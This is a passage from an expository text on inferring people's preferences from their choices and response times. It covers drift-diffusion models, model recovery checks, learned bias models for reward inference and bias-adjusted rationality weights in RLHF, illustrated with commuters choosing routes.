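where v is the difference in reward between the options and B is random noise. She takes the first option if S reaches ½ and the second if it reaches −½. The probability p of taking the first is then 1/(1 + exp(−v)), which is the softmax rule at temperature 1. The average final balance is p/2 − (1 − p)/2 = p − ½. It must equal v times the average decision time, so

v = (p − ½) / (average time)

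An indifferent commuter takes 0.25 units of time on average to choose a route. If she instead prefers the motorway by 2.94 on half her mornings and the old road by 2.94 on the others, she still splits her trips evenly overall. But she decides in about 0.15 units on average, because none of her choices is close.

Response times also help when choices are almost always the same. A commuter takes the better road on more than 99 per cent of mornings whether it is better by 5 or by 10, but she decides about twice as fast when it is better by 10.

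Decision times can help to separate how much a person cares from how carefully she chooses. Suppose Anna and Beth both take the better road on 84 per cent of mornings, but Beth takes four times as long to decide. An observer who saw only their choices would infer the same ratio of reward to temperature for both. According to the model, the longer times mean that Beth waits for twice as much evidence and that the difference between the roads matters half as much to her. This calculation assumes that their evidence is equally noisy and that the recorded times include only the time spent deciding.

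Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021), in *Time will tell*, need much weaker assumptions. They show that response times can reveal which option a person prefers without any assumption about the distribution of the noise. They assume that she chooses faster when the gap between the options, including any hidden payoffs, is larger. Suppose that within every time limit, however short, she has chosen the motorway at least as often as the old road. Then gaps above any given size favour the motorway at least as often as the old road, so the motorway must be at least as good on average.

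This protects the observer from being misled by hidden payoffs, which Haile and colleagues used to show how little an observer can infer from choice frequencies. In the earlier example, a commuter took the old road on 90 per cent of mornings, though it was worse on average, because a hidden advantage made it better by 0.5 on those days. On the other 10 per cent, the motorway was better by 14.5. She would choose the motorway very quickly on those mornings, so her fastest choices would all favour it. The observer would then know not to treat the 90 per cent as evidence that she prefers the old road.

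Response times can also correct estimates made from pooled choices. Suppose 80 per cent of commuters prefer the motorway by 1 and 20 per cent prefer the old road by 6. The motorway gets 58.5 per cent of the trips, so an observer infers an average preference for it of 0.34, but the true average is 0.4 in favour of the old road. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses response times to estimate that average when the record doesn't show who made which choice. The method assumes that each person follows the drift-diffusion model.

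A quick choice doesn't show its cause, since people can choose quickly out of habit or because they strongly prefer one option. Speed isn't a sign of instinct either. In *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*, selfish and generous choices took equally long once the researchers accounted for the strength of people's preferences.

The observer also has to record when a person decides. In *Biased sequential sampling underlies the effects of time pressure and delay*, people chose faster when the difference in value was larger, even under time pressure. This relationship was much weaker when they had to wait before answering, probably because many had already decided by the time they could answer. Similarly, a driver may choose her road over breakfast, and a record of her turns would not show how long she took to decide.

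### Why a better fit isn't enough

Most observers have only a record of choices, so they compare how well different models fit it. But a flexible model can fit the record perfectly even if its explanation for the variation is wrong.

Suppose an experimenter makes the motorway better by 2 on half the mornings and the old road better by 2 on the others. The commuter has a temperature of 1 and a habit that would give a 75/25 split in favour of the motorway if the roads were equally good. She takes the motorway on 96 per cent of the mornings when it is better, and the old road on 71 per cent of the mornings when that is better. A model with no habit can match both figures by using a temperature of 0.65 when the motorway is better and 2.2 when the old road is, but this wrongly implies that she chooses more carefully when the motorway is better. To tell the models apart, the experimenter could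 make the roads equally good. The model without a habit then predicts a 50/50 split, but she would take the motorway 75 per cent of the time.

Even a single fitted temperature includes part of the habit's effect, so the estimate is about 1.2 instead of 1. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* includes a similar simulation, in which players learn which of two options pays better but also favour one side. Leaving the side preference out of the model made the estimates of both the temperature and the learning rate much less accurate.

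A check called model recovery can show researchers in advance whether their data could distinguish the models. They simulate choices from each model, fit every model to each set of choices and count how often the model that generated the choices comes out best. *Ten simple rules* does this with five models of a person choosing 1,000 times between an option that pays off 20 per cent of the time and one that pays off 80 per cent. One model chooses at random with fixed probabilities, while the others respond to rewards, repeat past choices, or do both.

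When choices were fairly noisy, the random model always fitted best on data it had produced, but it also often fitted best on data from other models. When it fitted best, the probability that it had produced the data was only 54 per cent, assuming that all five models were equally likely beforehand. The most complex model, which combined learning with repetition, fitted best on only 30 per cent of its own data sets, but when it did fit best, the probability that it had produced the data was 97 per cent. A good fit for random choice is therefore weak evidence that a person doesn't care which option she gets.

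Some quantities are hard to separate even within the right model. In a two-option task in *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks*, the estimates of two kinds of exploration had a correlation of −0.79, so raising one and lowering the other could have little effect on how well the model fit. Parameter recovery was notably worse in the Horizon Task. In *A Healthy Fear of the Unknown*, simulated learners changed how fast they learned, and fitting a model that assumed a fixed learning rate made their choices look more random than they were.

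A model can also fit the data better than its rivals and still fail to behave like the person. *Ten simple rules* describes simulated learners whose good option sometimes became the bad one. A model that repeated past choices fitted them better than one that switched after a loss, because the learners often repeated themselves. But when the repetition model played the game, it never adapted to a reversal, because its choices did not depend on rewards. An observer who relied on the fit alone would have concluded that these learners acted out of habit.

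### Learning how a person's wants become actions

An observer can try to learn how a person plans from data, instead of choosing a cause from a list. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to predict what a person would do from a map and a reward function. They then kept the network fixed and adjusted the reward function until the prediction matched the observed behaviour.

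To get round Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, "On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference" assumes that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. This isn't enough, because a planner that always defeats the person's wishes can also be the same in every task. The paper therefore adds one of two further assumptions. Under the first, the observer knows the reward in some of the tasks and learns the planner from those. Under the second, the observer knows none of the rewards but assumes the person is close to optimal, so a neural network that models the planner first learns to imitate an optimal one and is then adjusted to fit the person's behaviour.

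They tested both versions on simulated people in small grid worlds. Some planned perfectly, while others were impatient, short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident. They simulated each type with and without random errors. The observer saw 8,000 policies and, in the first version, was also given the reward for 7,000 of them. The table shows the share of the available reward that someone would earn by planning perfectly for the inferred reward function.

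| Observer's method | Share of the available reward |
|---|---|
| Assume an optimal person | 67.0% |
| Assume a Boltzmann-rational person | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner, with some rewards known | 89.5% |
| Learn the planner, starting close to optimal | 86.4% |
| Learn the planner with neither assumption | 2.6% |

The last row illustrates the theorem. For the optimal simulated person, this version inferred almost worthless rewards, yet it predicted actions on new maps more accurately than any other method (72 per cent, compared with 64 per cent for the version that started close to optimal).

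Shah and colleagues are cautious about the successful versions because the network plans imprecisely. When they replaced it with an exact planning calculation, the share for an optimal person rose from 87 to 98 per cent. They conclude that the loss from imprecise planning is much larger than the benefit of learning the biases. That seems too pessimistic for people who make random errors. The exact calculation did better for all six simulated people without such errors, but its share fell to 9 per cent for a Boltzmann-rational person and averaged only 72 per cent across all twelve. The more serious limits are that no real people took part and that, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge, people probably have different biases in different tasks.

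In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) leave out the planner and train a network to infer reward directly from behaviour, using examples in which the reward is already known. The behaviour doesn't have to be an attempt to do the task. In one test, a simulated robot arm only reached towards the place where an object should go, without picking the object up. The method inferred a reward function from these gestures. A robot trained on that function covered 82 per cent of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90 per cent for a robot trained on the true reward. Methods that imitated the gestures made no progress. On Shah and colleagues' grid worlds, the method came close to the maximum for every type of simulated person.

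The method needs a lot of labelled data. Most of the robot experiments used 1,280 tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 situations labelled with their rewards. With 80 tasks and 100 labels per task, a robot that had to move an object covered only 2 per cent of the distance. The simulator supplied the labels, but an observer of commuters would first have to find out what many of them wanted.

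Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with enough data and a suitable network, the method gives the best possible estimate on average. This doesn't guarantee that it can separate causes that lead to the same behaviour. Suppose 70 per cent of the commuters in the training data who split their trips evenly are indifferent, and the other 30 per cent prefer the old road by 2.2 but have a habit that cancels this. For another commuter who splits trips evenly, the method will estimate a preference of 0.66, which is wrong for both kinds of commuter. The guarantee also holds only if new people behave like those in the training data, so in a town with more habitual drivers the estimate would be wrong even on average.

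### Discounting choices that look biased

Developers of language models face the same problem when they train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers. The usual formula is the softmax rule, with a rationality parameter β in place of one divided by the temperature. Developers normally give every comparison the same β. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, instead ask another language model to estimate the probability D that a known cognitive bias explains the person's choice. They then set

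β = 1 / (1 + exp( −k (θ − D) ))

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half and k sets how sharply it falls. If θ is 0.5 and k is 10, a choice with D = 0.1 gets a β of 0.98 and one with D = 0.9 gets 0.02. At 0.02 the softmax rule treats the choice as little better than a coin toss, so the reward model learns almost nothing from it.

The main test used about 30,000 questions designed to trigger cognitive biases. Horter and colleagues labelled the biased answer as the preferred one three times as often as the unbiased answer. When they trained a language model on these labels with a fixed β, whichever value they used, it gave the unbiased answer about 2 per cent of the time. This is to be expected, because a fixed β can rescale the inferred rewards but can't reverse their order. When they adjusted β for each comparison, the model gave the unbiased answer 68 per cent of the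 time, compared with 42 per cent before this training.

The improvement depended on whether the judging model could identify the bias. The adjusted version beat the fixed one by over 80 percentage points on the 21 types of bias that the model identified more than 85 per cent of the time, but gained at most 1 point on the four that it identified less than 55 per cent of the time. The method also needed 20 checked examples for each type of bias to correct the judging model's consistent errors.

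Horter and colleagues made the biased labels themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how well the judge would detect biases in real people's choices. The questions also had an answer that the researchers could treat as unbiased, but there is no such answer for a commuter's choice of road. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule what people say they prefer risks being paternalistic. A judge that considers long detours irrational would discount every trip along the river by someone who enjoys the view.
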